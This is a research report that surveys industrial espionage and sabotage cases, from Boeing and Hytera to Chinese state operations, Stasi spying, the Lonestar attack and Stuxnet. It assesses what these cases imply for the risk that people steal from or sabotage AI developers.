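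The payroll software company Rippling sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, accusing it of paying a Rippling manager in Dublin to spy. Rippling says the manager searched its internal messages for information about sales prospects, customers and Deel. To test its suspicions, Rippling sent Deel's leadership a letter mentioning an internal message channel that held nothing of interest. Rippling says the manager searched for that channel soon afterwards.

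The manager later said in a sworn statement to an Irish court that Deel's chief executive had recruited him and that he received about €5,000 a month. He also admitted destroying his phone. By the grades set out earlier, his statement is an admission about his own conduct but only an allegation about Deel. Deel denied wrongdoing and called the suit an attempt to smear it. It sued Rippling in turn, alleging that a Rippling employee had posed as a customer to study Deel's products. Rippling has denied doing anything improper.

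### Who carries the secrets, and what they take

All seven cases involved someone who had changed employers or was allegedly taking a competitor's money. None began with an outsider breaking in, which is consistent with the emphasis RAND's experts placed on insiders.

Branch, Levandowski and Hytera's engineers took material with them when they changed jobs, whereas Chen got new material after leaving, from former colleagues who had stayed and were willing to answer questions. Ordinary exit checks, such as searching a departing employee's downloads, might catch people who take material with them but would have missed Chen.

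Companies have mostly stolen documents and code. Ticketmaster fits this pattern least well, because it gained a continuing view of a rival's business. The material in the Rippling case is also mostly commercial. Boeing took both cost data that mattered for one bid and technical data that could have stayed useful for longer.

Unlike the cases above, a smaller incident at Boeing involved no bribe or change of jobs. In 1998 an Army official accidentally left documents from Raytheon, another defence company, at a Boeing site while the two were competing for a missile defence contract. According to the Air Force memo, Boeing's staff copied and analysed the documents instead of returning them. At least one of the employees involved also had a part in the Lockheed affair.

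The Los Angeles Times' *Jury Finds Boeing Did Not Retaliate* describes a more typical case in Boeing's satellite business. An employee reported that a colleague who had come from Lockheed had nearly 9,000 pages of Lockheed documents, and Boeing eventually fired the colleague. The employee who made the report lost his own job about a year later and sued. Boeing said the reason was cost-cutting, and the jury agreed that it was not retaliation.

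Paper and files dominate these cases, probably in part because investigators can recover and count them, and a page marked "proprietary" is hard to explain away. Investigators have much more trouble catching an engineer who remembers what a former employer's rocket cost and mentions it in a meeting. Seven cases built on recovered files are therefore weak evidence of how often companies gain from secrets that people remember.

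### What did the leaders know?

The evidence against management is strongest for Hytera, which pleaded guilty and which an appeals court described as directing the theft. A jury convicted Sinovel as a company, and a Ticketmaster division head admitted taking part. Such proof exists in three of the seven cases, so it does not seem rare.

Company involvement is probably rare, though. These cases are famous partly for what they revealed about the company. Thefts by a lone employee whose new employer knew nothing seldom attract as much attention, and this selection excludes them because it covers only cases where a rival gained or stood to gain. Prosecutors also fail, as in 2024, when a US judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of stealing secrets from Micron.

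It never became clear how far Boeing's management was responsible for the theft of Lockheed documents. The company blamed "a handful of its employees", but the Air Force memo claimed that at least one senior executive had a Lockheed document and that another may have encouraged people to take them. In 2004 prosecutors charged a third man, Larry Satchell, who led Boeing's "Capture Team". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Boeing manager charged in trade secrets case* (2004) states that Boeing had directed this team to gather technical and cost data about Lockheed's bid. Such an instruction can be lawful, since companies routinely study their competitors, but it also gives ambitious staff a reason to accept documents they should refuse.

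Prosecutors alleged that Satchell gave Lockheed's cost data to a colleague in 1997 and two years later asked him to destroy the records. In other cases, Lu deleted Chen's images and Rippling's manager got rid of his phone. Proof that leaders ordered a theft is scarce partly because the people involved destroy evidence, so the lack of such proof in the court record is weaker support for a company's innocence than it first appears.

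Theft often happens without an order from the company. Chen wanted to do well at a new job, and if the prosecutors' account is right, Erskine wanted help with a bid. Uber bought a company after investigators had warned it about the founder's files. Much conduct falls between ordering a theft and knowing nothing about it, such as hiring someone with suspiciously exact knowledge and asking no questions. Courts find such conduct difficult to judge.

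### What carries over to AI developers?

AI developers resemble these companies most in their hiring. They recruit constantly from one another, and their staff often know each other from university, earlier jobs or conferences. That gives a rival the kind of contacts that Chen used at TSMC. New recruits are also under pressure to show results quickly, and using a method they remember from their last employer is an easy way to do so.

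Much valuable AI know-how is more compact than what was stolen in the older cases. Boeing's staff needed thousands of pages to reconstruct a bid, and a thief had to copy American Superconductor's control code to use it. A rival could learn an algorithmic insight in conversation, without anybody copying a file, and most of the evidence that convicted people in the older cases would then not exist. xAI's failed suit against OpenAI shows that it is already hard to implicate a new employer, even when the claimant says that departing staff took files.

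AI methods also go out of date far sooner than the technology stolen in these cases. Hytera sold its copied radios for about ten years, and the rockets in the Boeing case were meant to fly until 2020. Four years passed between the first report at Boeing and the Air Force's penalties. The computing needed for a given AI result halves every eight months, so over four years it falls by a factor of 64, and a method stolen at the start would be nearly worthless by the end. Taiwan's courts took only about a year from TSMC's report to the final sentences, but even that is long enough for a stolen method to fall well behind.

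A single theft is worth less because the advantage fades, but a court order to stop using the secret is also less useful, because it will probably arrive after the thief has moved on to something better. Compensation for the thief's past gains therefore matters more than an injunction, and the claimant has to prove those gains with evidence from inside the rival's research programme.

Because stolen information goes out of date quickly, a rival also gains more from a source who stays in the job and can keep supplying updates than from an engineer who leaves with a hard drive. Chen's requests went on for about two years, and Rippling alleges monthly payments. Such an arrangement is riskier for everyone involved, because each new request gives the victim another chance to notice, as TSMC did.

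The earlier estimate of up to $400 million saved on one training run is larger than most of the penalties in these cases, and more than Uber, Sinovel, Ticketmaster or Tokyo Electron paid. This suggests that a fine the size of Tokyo Electron's would do little to deter a leading AI developer. It doesn't show that theft is profitable, because $400 million is an upper limit and the companies also had legal fees, lost managers and got bad publicity.

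Boeing's heaviest penalty came from its customer, the Air Force, which could take launches away because it was buying most of them. It did not have to wait for a criminal trial. AI developers sell to many businesses and individuals, few of whom would switch suppliers because theirs had stolen a competitor's training method. A government that buys AI for its armed forces could impose a similar penalty, but if only two or three companies can meet its needs, it may grant waivers as the Air Force did.

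## What changes when a state backs the theft?

The companies in the older cases got other firms' secrets through people they hired, paid or already knew. A state can do the same, but it also employs intelligence officers whose job is to recruit sources, and military hackers who can spend years inside a foreign network. It also controls territory where foreign police cannot make arrests. When a government directs, pays for or carries out a theft to benefit its own industry or military, the thief can draw on all of this.

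Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal companies' commercial secrets and traced 129 of them to China. Many of the people involved meant to found a start-up or supply a small company, so 129 is not a count of Chinese government operations. But the thieves concentrated on what governments care about. Of the industries they targeted, 88 percent make products with military as well as civilian uses, compared with 47 percent of all industries.

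### An intelligence officer and a jet engine

Yanjun Xu was a career intelligence officer in China's Ministry of State Security. From at least 2013, he used aliases, front companies and universities to seek the secrets of leading aviation companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu invited the companies' employees to China, often to give a university lecture, and paid their travel costs and a stipend. While officers took the guests to dinner, Xu's colleagues searched the computers in the guests' hotel rooms. A private company could also invite a rival's employees to lecture, but searching their hotel rooms would be a large risk.

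Xu wanted a composite fan module made by GE Aviation that no other company had managed to duplicate. A GE employee gave a talk in China in 2017 and met Xu there. The FBI then took over their correspondence, posing as the employee, and GE helped by supplying a two-page document with a warning label. Xu asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. Police were waiting when he arrived in Belgium with cash in April 2018.

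A US jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The GE charges concerned an attempt, but the trial also produced evidence of an earlier operation that got further. Xu had recruited insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China, and one of them planted malware on a visiting French colleague's computer to try to reach the company's network in France. The company was exposed because it had a plant in the country that was spying on it.

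Xu served about a third of the sentence. Biden (2024), in *Executive Grant of Clemency*, commuted the rest on condition that Xu leave the United States and not return. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that the commutation was part of a trade for three Americans China was holding. The trade also freed Ji Chaoqun, an agent Xu had run in Chicago who had joined the US Army. A company has nothing comparable to offer for the release of an imprisoned spy.

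### Years inside other people's networks

Su Bin owned a small business specialising in aircraft cable harnesses. From October 2008 to March 2014, he worked with two Chinese military officers who broke into the networks of Boeing and other defence contractors. The officers sent Su lists of the files they could reach. Su, who knew the industry, chose which ones to steal and translated some of the stolen material from English into Chinese. The group also wrote reports for the General Staff of the Chinese military on what it had stolen and how valuable the material was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

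The group took about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft, as well as data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The Register (2016) reported that the theft affected 32 US projects and quoted an email in which Su wrote that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". Su also admitted hoping to sell the material, so the theft had both a commercial and a military purpose. Canadian police arrested Su in 2014 but could not reach the two officers, who were in China. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received 46 months in prison.

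What China gained is less certain. Kidwell writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that much of the material was neither classified nor export-controlled, but that together it let Chinese engineers copy many components and save much time and money on research and testing. Kidwell is the historian of the US Air Force agency that helped to calculate the loss, so this account comes from the victim's side. China's Y-20 transport aircraft looks like the C-17, but aircraft that do the same job tend to look alike. Business Insider reports that it is unclear whether the stolen data shaped the Y-20, and Beijing denies stealing US technology for its weapons.

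In January 2010, Google announced that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and Adobe confirmed an attack on its own network. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora and found that the intruders had gone after the systems where companies keep their source code.

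Google also said that the attackers had tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. A competitor would have little use for that email, which is one reason to suspect a state. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. China denied involvement, and no court has tested the accusation. It remains an allegation by the grades set out earlier, although it is detailed and comes from a victim that gave up a large market over the attack.

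### Memory chips from Idaho and South Korea

Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, accused the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC of taking its designs for a joint project with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. US prosecutors charged both companies and three individuals in 2018. Two years later, UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, according to the US Justice Department's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. In return, prosecutors dropped the more serious charges of economic espionage and conspiracy against UMC, the South China Morning Post reported.

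The case against Jinhua failed even though UMC, its partner in the project, had admitted theft and helped prosecutors. After a trial without a jury, a judge ruled in February 2024 that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Micron had already settled its own dispute with Jinhua in December 2023. The acquittal came more than five years after the US Commerce Department blacklisted Jinhua as a threat to national security. Governments can impose trade restrictions without a trial, so they can act much faster than through a prosecution, but they can also restrict a company that a court later acquits.

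South Korean prosecutors have had more success by pursuing individuals. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, on a process for making 18-nanometre memory chips. In 2016 the process leaked to CXMT, a Chinese company founded that year with money from the city of Hefei. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026) reports that CXMT went on to mass production and gained about 5 percent of the world market. It contrasts a prison sentence of six years and four months with estimated damage to the Korean economy of tens of trillions of won. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how many sales CXMT would have won with its own technology.

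*Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a former Samsung engineer told a Korean court CXMT had used the leaked technology to skip years of research. In September 2026, a former Samsung manager appealing against a heavy sentence admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). Statements from people who took part are better evidence than a resemblance between products. But defendants who hope for a shorter sentence have reasons to cooperate, and their statements don't establish whether any government told CXMT to use the technology.

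South Korea's industrial technology law punishes people who take a designated "national core technology" for use abroad, whether or not a foreign government stands to benefit, so Korean prosecutors did not need to settle that question. US prosecutors who charge economic espionage must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

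### Why a government's role is hard to prove

Evidence that a government ordered a theft is mostly in its own offices, just as evidence of an order from a rival's executives is mostly in theirs. US investigators cannot search a foreign government's offices, and few witnesses will travel to testify. Xu's case was unusual because he was an intelligence officer, unknowingly wrote incriminating messages to the FBI, and then flew to a country that would extradite him.

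To prove economic espionage under US law, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. A person can intend to help a government without any official having asked, so a conviction does not show that a state directed the theft. Intent is also hard to prove. According to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, a judge acquitted Linwei Ding on the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved intent.

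It can be unclear whether a theft is linked to a state, as the case of Chenguang Gong shows. In 2023 Gong, an engineer, moved more than 3,600 files, including blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches, from a Los Angeles-area company to personal storage devices. Gong took more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors, which looks like ordinary theft by a departing employee. But between about 2014 and 2022, Gong had also applied repeatedly to Chinese "talent programs", government schemes that recruit experts from abroad, and had stressed the military uses of the technology Gong was offering.

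Prosecutors argued that the theft was the culmination of a long effort to help China's military, but Gong admitted only a single count of trade secret theft in July 2025 and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The state's role is especially hard to establish when talent programmes are involved. More than 7,000 people had joined the largest programme by 2018, and most research collaboration is legitimate. But a government that offers money for expertise will attract some people who bring stolen files, even if no official asks for them.

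State-owned companies raise a different problem, because bringing them to trial can take much longer than convicting the individuals who help them. The US accused Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to the indictment, Chinese officials had made the method a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees and signed contracts with Pangang worth about $28 million. A court convicted Liew in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had charged the companies in 2012, but the companies' trial did not begin until July 2026.

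The companies spent years arguing that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summons, since they had no US office to receive it. Their success helped to prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. They then claimed the immunity that foreign states have in US courts. Sidley explains that the espionage law defines a state body broadly enough that it can cover indirect ownership, whereas immunity requires direct majority ownership. Pangang met the first definition but not the second, so prosecutors could charge it and it could not claim immunity. A company that the state owned directly might have avoided trial.

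Prosecutors won those arguments but abandoned the case on 13 July 2026, six days into the trial, without giving a reason. The dismissal suggests that a government with ample resources could struggle to prove what a foreign company did decades ago, even when it had already convicted an accomplice. It does not establish that Pangang was innocent.

Pressure to bring such cases has also caused harm. Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors sometimes charged academics with hiding foreign ties when there was no direct evidence that they had passed on technology. Critics accused the initiative of racial profiling.

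### China's denials and other countries' spies

China's government rejects the US account. When its citizens came home in the 2024 exchange, it said the US had held them for "political purposes", according to the Associated Press' *What the U.S. gave to China for release of 3 imprisoned Americans* (2024). Chinese officials also accuse the US of being the world's leading hacker. In 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The US considers spying for national security normal, but not spying to help companies. That distinction is hard to apply to technology with both military and commercial uses, such as aircraft engines and some AI models.

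Other states have stolen technology too. Kao and Tadepalli note that Congress passed the 1996 espionage law partly out of concern about France, which was suspected of spying to build a computer industry. The young United States sent agents to Britain to get textile machinery and workers who could run it. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb copied a US design that two spies had supplied independently. Getting it from both gave Soviet scientists some assurance that the design was not a trick.

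### Does it pay?

The best evidence comes from East Germany. Its security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and universities, many of them mid-ranking engineers. A database listing the date, source and keywords of each item they sent to East Germany survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to measure what the spying was worth.

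They used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector in both East and West, they calculated total factor productivity, which is how much output the sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Then they tested whether sectors that received more information, relative to their output, caught up faster over the following three years. The test allowed for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected every sector, patents, and how far behind each sector began.

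The Stasi may have spied hardest where East Germany was already falling behind, which would hide some of the benefit. So the economists also looked at informants who suddenly stopped reporting, often perhaps for reasons that had little to do with how East German industry was doing, such as retiring or losing their jobs. This method gave larger estimates than the main one. As a further check, they compared West Germany with 18 other countries that did not receive the Stasi's information, and found almost no relationship between the spying and those countries' productivity.

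Glitz and Meyersson's main finding is that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly €10 billion a year. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, also titled *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, implied an effect of only about 6 percent, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

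Either way, East Germany remained far behind. The 2017 paper put West German productivity in 1989 at nearly three times the eastern level. In computers and electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, it was about five times as high. That gap had widened since 1972 despite the spying, but without espionage West German productivity in the sector would have been more than six times as high.

Most of what the Stasi collected was of little use. Its own analysts rated only 2.8 percent of assessed items as "very valuable", and these accounted for most of the measurable benefit. The gains were largest in sectors already close to the West German level, probably because engineers in those sectors could understand and apply what they received.

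Sectors that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents, apparently because East German industry did less research of its own when it could get the results from the Stasi. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the programme was ultimately a failure, according to Georgia Tech. East Germany copied a leading IBM computer of the 1960s, but making a 1-megabit memory chip later required far more than stolen documents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" rather than to lead.

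These results may not fully apply today. East Germany had a planned economy and faced a Western trade embargo, so it had few lawful ways to get the technology it stole. A country that can buy equipment, hire foreign experts and read published research has less to gain from each stolen document.

Kao and Tadepalli studied more recent cases and found that revenue and research spending at companies that lost secrets fell by about 40 percent within five years, compared with other companies in the same industry. Companies where attempted thefts failed had no such fall, which suggests that the theft itself caused the decline. But the sample includes only publicly known cases, which may be the worst ones.

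More surprisingly, Chinese exports in the affected industries showed no net gain over ten years, even though US exports fell sharply. China may have been unable to use much of what was stolen. But exports are an incomplete measure because they exclude sales within China and anything built for its armed forces. CXMT, for example, could gain a great deal by replacing imported chips in China without exporting any of its own.

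### A rival with help it did not ask for

An intelligence service chooses its own targets and may pass what it steals to a domestic company whose managers never asked for it. The managers might receive an unsourced technical summary, or a grant to pursue an approach that the stolen material suggests will work. An AI developer therefore can't judge its exposure by how honest a competitor's executives seem. Suing the competitor would also be difficult, because its executives could truthfully deny ordering the theft.

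If the East German pattern holds, a state's help is most useful to a developer that is only slightly behind and has the chips and staff to use it. A state without a capable developer of its own would gain much less. The same evidence suggests that a few secrets account for most of the potential loss, so a company that guards everything equally is probably putting much of its effort into protecting documents that wouldn't help a rival.

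Kao and Tadepalli found that stolen secrets reduced revenue most in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a key technology stays valuable for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research and their methods go out of date quickly, so a single theft should hurt them less than it would a pigment manufacturer. But this gives them little protection against an intruder like Su's group, which stayed for more than five years and could keep replacing old material with new. Against a state, finding intruders and informants sooner may matter as much as keeping them out.

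To stop a state operation, a company has to plan for attackers above OC3, and few could do that alone. GE Aviation caught Xu because it worked with the FBI, which could impersonate an employee and arrange an arrest abroad. A developer that reports a suspicious approach early gives investigators the same chance. If it discovers the theft only afterwards, its government may be able to restrict the rival's trade but not to prove who ordered the operation. The restrictions may then punish a rival that knew nothing about the theft.

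## Who has sabotaged a company's technology, and why?

A saboteur aims to leave the victim worse off and may end up with nothing to use, unlike the thieves described so far, who wanted to use what they took. Most of the people known to have sabotaged a company's technology worked there or had recently left. Governments are behind the most elaborate cases. Few cases have a competitor behind them, and only one of the three lawsuits below that accuse a competitor succeeded on its main claim.

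### Employees with a grievance

Tim Lloyd was chief programmer at Omega Engineering, a New Jersey manufacturer whose customers included NASA and the US Navy. Omega demoted him after 11 years, according to CIOL's *Computer programmer sentenced in NJ sabotage case*, and later fired him. On 31 July 1996, a hidden program deleted the software that ran the company's manufacturing machines. Omega lost more than $10 million, spent another $2 million on reprogramming and eventually laid off 80 people, as Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* reports.

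A jury convicted Lloyd in May 2000. The judge then set the verdict aside because a juror worried that television news about a computer virus had affected her decision, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*. An appeals court reinstated the verdict in October 2001. Network World's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* (2002) reports that Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to repay over $2 million.

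Davis Lu, a software developer, lost responsibilities and system access in a corporate reorganisation in 2018. Prosecutors did not name his employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies it as Eaton, a power management company. Lu planted code that crashed the company's servers. He also planted a program, with his initials in its name, that would lock out every user if the company removed him from its staff directory. Thousands of users around the world lost access when the company dismissed him in September 2019.

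The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Lloyd did at least ten times as much damage and got a slightly shorter sentence.

### How typical are Lloyd and Lu?

The US Secret Service and the CERT programme, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 acts of sabotage that insiders committed in the US between 1996 and 2002, in sectors such as banking, government and telecommunications. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) traces each incident back to when the insider first thought of it, using court records, investigators' files and interviews.

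The study found that revenge at least partly motivated 84 percent of the incidents. In 92 percent, a specific event or series of events triggered the attack. The most common triggers were, in order, losing the job, a dispute with the employer, and a demotion or transfer. Former employees and contractors carried out 59 percent of the attacks, and 86 percent of the saboteurs had technical jobs. Most had not considered how severe the consequences might be for them, so the threat of a longer sentence would probably have deterred few.

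The figure for revenge is less informative about competitors than it looks, because Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money or information. An employee paid by a rival company to damage a system would probably not have been in the sample. The researchers also found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and they caution that these may not represent the cases that companies keep private.

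Four in five of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone, such as arguing with colleagues, missing work or doing their jobs badly. In 31 percent of cases, someone else knew something about the saboteur's plans or actions. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, re-examined the 30 cases with the fullest records. All 30 saboteurs had been disappointed in something they expected from their employer, and 97 percent had drawn attention for worrying behaviour. Before the attack, 87 percent had taken technical steps that the employer failed to detect, such as using hacking tools or setting up secret accounts.

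These signs are easier to interpret after an attack than before it, because neither study compared the saboteurs with employees who had similar complaints and did no harm. Suppose one of a company's 5,000 employees is planning sabotage, and one in twenty of the others is often late or quarrelsome. A manager who looks for such behaviour will find about 250 harmless people along with the saboteur.

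The findings about access are more useful. In about a quarter of the 49 cases, the saboteur had left the company but the employer had not turned off their access. Keeney and colleagues begin with an unnamed case that closely matches Lloyd's. The saboteur had first got hold of the only backup copies. With another copy, the company could have restored its software instead of rewriting it.

Moore and colleagues report losses ranging from $500 to tens of millions of dollars. AI developers also employ people with wide access and ordinary workplace grievances. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting its model training.

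### The attack on Lonestar

The clearest case of sabotage by a competitor comes from Liberia, where Cellcom, the second-largest mobile phone company, had fought a price war with Lonestar, the largest, for about a decade. Cellcom's chief executive, Avishai Marziano, hired Daniel Kaye, a British freelance hacker, at first for something closer to espionage. According to The Business Standard's *The hacker who took down a country*, Marziano told Kaye to search Lonestar's network for evidence of bribery or other misconduct. Kaye found none and sent Marziano a customer database instead.

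They then flooded Lonestar's network with traffic. The attacks began in October 2015 and became much heavier a year later, after Marziano agreed to pay $10,000 a month. Kaye later told a German prosecutor that the aim was to annoy Lonestar's customers until they switched to Cellcom, and added that "there aren't that many options in Liberia". British prosecutors gave the same motive at Kaye's sentencing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019).

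Lonestar had 1.5 million customers, and at the worst point their internet access slowed and then stopped. Some foreign media reported that the whole country was offline, which The Bush Chicken, a Liberian news site, thought was exaggerated.

Police found Kaye because the attack spread. In November 2016, the software he was using reached Germany and crashed the routers of Deutsche Telekom's customers, apparently by accident. German police traced it to Kaye, and British police arrested him in February 2017, soon after Marziano handed him another $10,000 in cash. Liberia lacked even basic computer crime laws at the time, so Kaye might well have gone free if the damage had stayed there.

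Kaye pleaded guilty and received 32 months in prison in January 2019. British police also arrested Marziano, in August 2017, but released him without charge. Early coverage attributed the attack to one senior employee. FrontPage Africa, citing CNN, reported there was no suggestion Cellcom had known about it.

A civil court went further in 2023, holding Kaye, Marziano and another Cellcom employee liable, according to *Lonestar successful in first ever "cyber-attack" claim in the Commercial Court* (2023), by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for Lonestar. The judge also held Cellcom and its former owner vicariously liable, meaning they were responsible for their employees' wrongdoing whether or not anyone else there knew of it. The French group Orange had bought Cellcom in April 2016 and renamed it Orange Liberia. Orange says it knew nothing about Kaye until Lonestar sued. None of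 the three men took part in the trial, so the judge never heard their side.

The timing is odd if the aim was to make money. Cellcom's owners had already sold the company when the heaviest attacks took place, although Marziano was still running it. He may have hoped to impress the new owners, or he may simply have wanted to beat Lonestar after years of public insults between the two companies.

Lonestar won its case but recovered much less than the roughly $50 million it claimed. The judge awarded $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for wasted spending, according to *Commercial Court delivers judgment in first ever cyber attack claim* by One Essex Court, whose barristers acted for Orange Liberia. That was less than an earlier settlement offer, so Lonestar had to pay Orange Liberia's legal costs from the date of the offer. The judge wrote in the High Court of Justice's *Lonestar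 Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye* (2023) that Lonestar's only factual witness had overstated how much the attacks mattered at the time. Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* adds that Lonestar had failed to keep technical data on the effects of many of the attacks. Without such records, it is hard to show which customers left because of an attack rather than for one of the many other reasons people leave a phone company.

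### Who leaked the television codes?

NDS made the security systems, including smart cards, that let paying viewers unscramble satellite television. Rupert Murdoch's media company, News Corporation, owned about 80 percent of NDS. In 2002, NDS's French competitor Canal+ sued it for $1 billion. Canal+ alleged that NDS engineers had broken the security of Canal+ cards and that an NDS employee had leaked the codes to a piracy website, after which counterfeit cards spread through pubs and market stalls.

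If the allegation were true, NDS would have harmed a competitor without touching that company's systems, since the pirates did the damage. NDS called the claim "outrageous and baseless" and blamed the piracy on Canal+'s inferior technology, according to Pinsent Masons' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*. No court decided who was right. Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit* reports that Canal+ dropped the suit after its parent company sold an Italian broadcaster to News Corporation and Telecom Italia.

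EchoStar, a US satellite broadcaster, made a similar accusation and took it to trial. In December 2000, someone using an alias published a way to break its cards, and EchoStar spent about $94.6 million replacing them. Two NDS employees had reverse engineered one of the cards and written a report on its weaknesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008). EchoStar argued that NDS was also behind the publication.

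The jury disagreed, finding only that NDS had once received EchoStar's signal without permission while testing a piracy method. It put the actual harm at $45.69. EchoStar, which had sought nearly $2 billion, won less than $2,000. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the judges treated NDS as the winner and ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million of NDS's legal fees. NDS received close to $19 million after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Digital TV Europe's *NDS claims win in Echostar case* (2012).

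The accusations came back in March 2012, when the BBC interviewed a hacker who said NDS had funded his website and had him distribute the codes of ONdigital, a British broadcaster that had since closed. NDS denied this, according to Digital TV Europe's *NDS denies ONdigital hacking claims*. Advanced Television's *TV hacking* (2012) noted that NDS admitted breaking competitors' security to test it, which the industry accepted as normal, but strenuously denied leaking the results.

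The only court to hear the evidence on a leak cleared NDS of it, and the other accusations remain unproven. The dispute was hard to settle because a company that lawfully studies a competitor's product learns what a saboteur would need to know. Only leaking that knowledge would be sabotage, and an anonymous post could come from anyone who has worked out the same thing.

### Sabotage by governments

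Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Journalists citing unnamed officials have attributed Stuxnet to the US and Israel. Few experts doubt this, but neither government has officially admitted it.

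The motive for Stuxnet was almost certainly to delay an Iranian nuclear weapon without going to war. Theft would have been pointless, because the US had enriched uranium for decades and had little to learn from Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet hid its effects from the plant's operators, who could reasonably have blamed bad parts or bad workmanship. It was discovered after it spread to unintended computers, much as Kaye's software led police to him after it reached Germany.

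The Farewell affair is older and much less certain. In 1981, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, photographed about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to obtain Western technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer. These facts are well established, and Weiss (1996) set them out in *Duping the Soviets*, published in the CIA's own journal.

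Weiss, an economist who had worked for the National Security Council, also described how the US used the documents. Because the Americans now knew what the KGB was looking for, they could let it obtain versions with hidden flaws. Weiss wrote that defective computer chips, turbines and factory plans reached the Soviet Union this way. He was a participant describing an operation he said he had proposed. The CIA published his account, which gives it some weight, but an intelligence agency also has reasons to advertise its successes.

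The best-known part of the story has the weakest evidence. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary who had also worked for the National Security Council, wrote that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A column published in the Taipei Times (2004) repeated the claim and credited Weiss with engineering the sabotage, but it drew on Reed's memoir and so is not a second source. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion. A retired KGB officer from the region said that the only blast he knew of that year was caused by poor construction, and no government has released a record that confirms Reed's version.

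Even without the explosion, the Farewell affair shows that a victim that learns what a thief wants can tamper with it and let the theft go ahead. The thief then has to test everything it takes, which uses up some of the time and money the theft was supposed to save.

### Why would a company choose damage over theft?

Lloyd and Lu gained nothing from the harm they did, and anger adequately explains their conduct. The governments behind Stuxnet and the Farewell operation feared an enemy's weapons and had little reason to worry about lawsuits. A company usually wants profit, and theft tends to be more profitable than sabotage. Hytera sold radios based on Motorola's technology for a decade, whereas sabotaging Motorola's development work would not have given Hytera a digital radio to sell.

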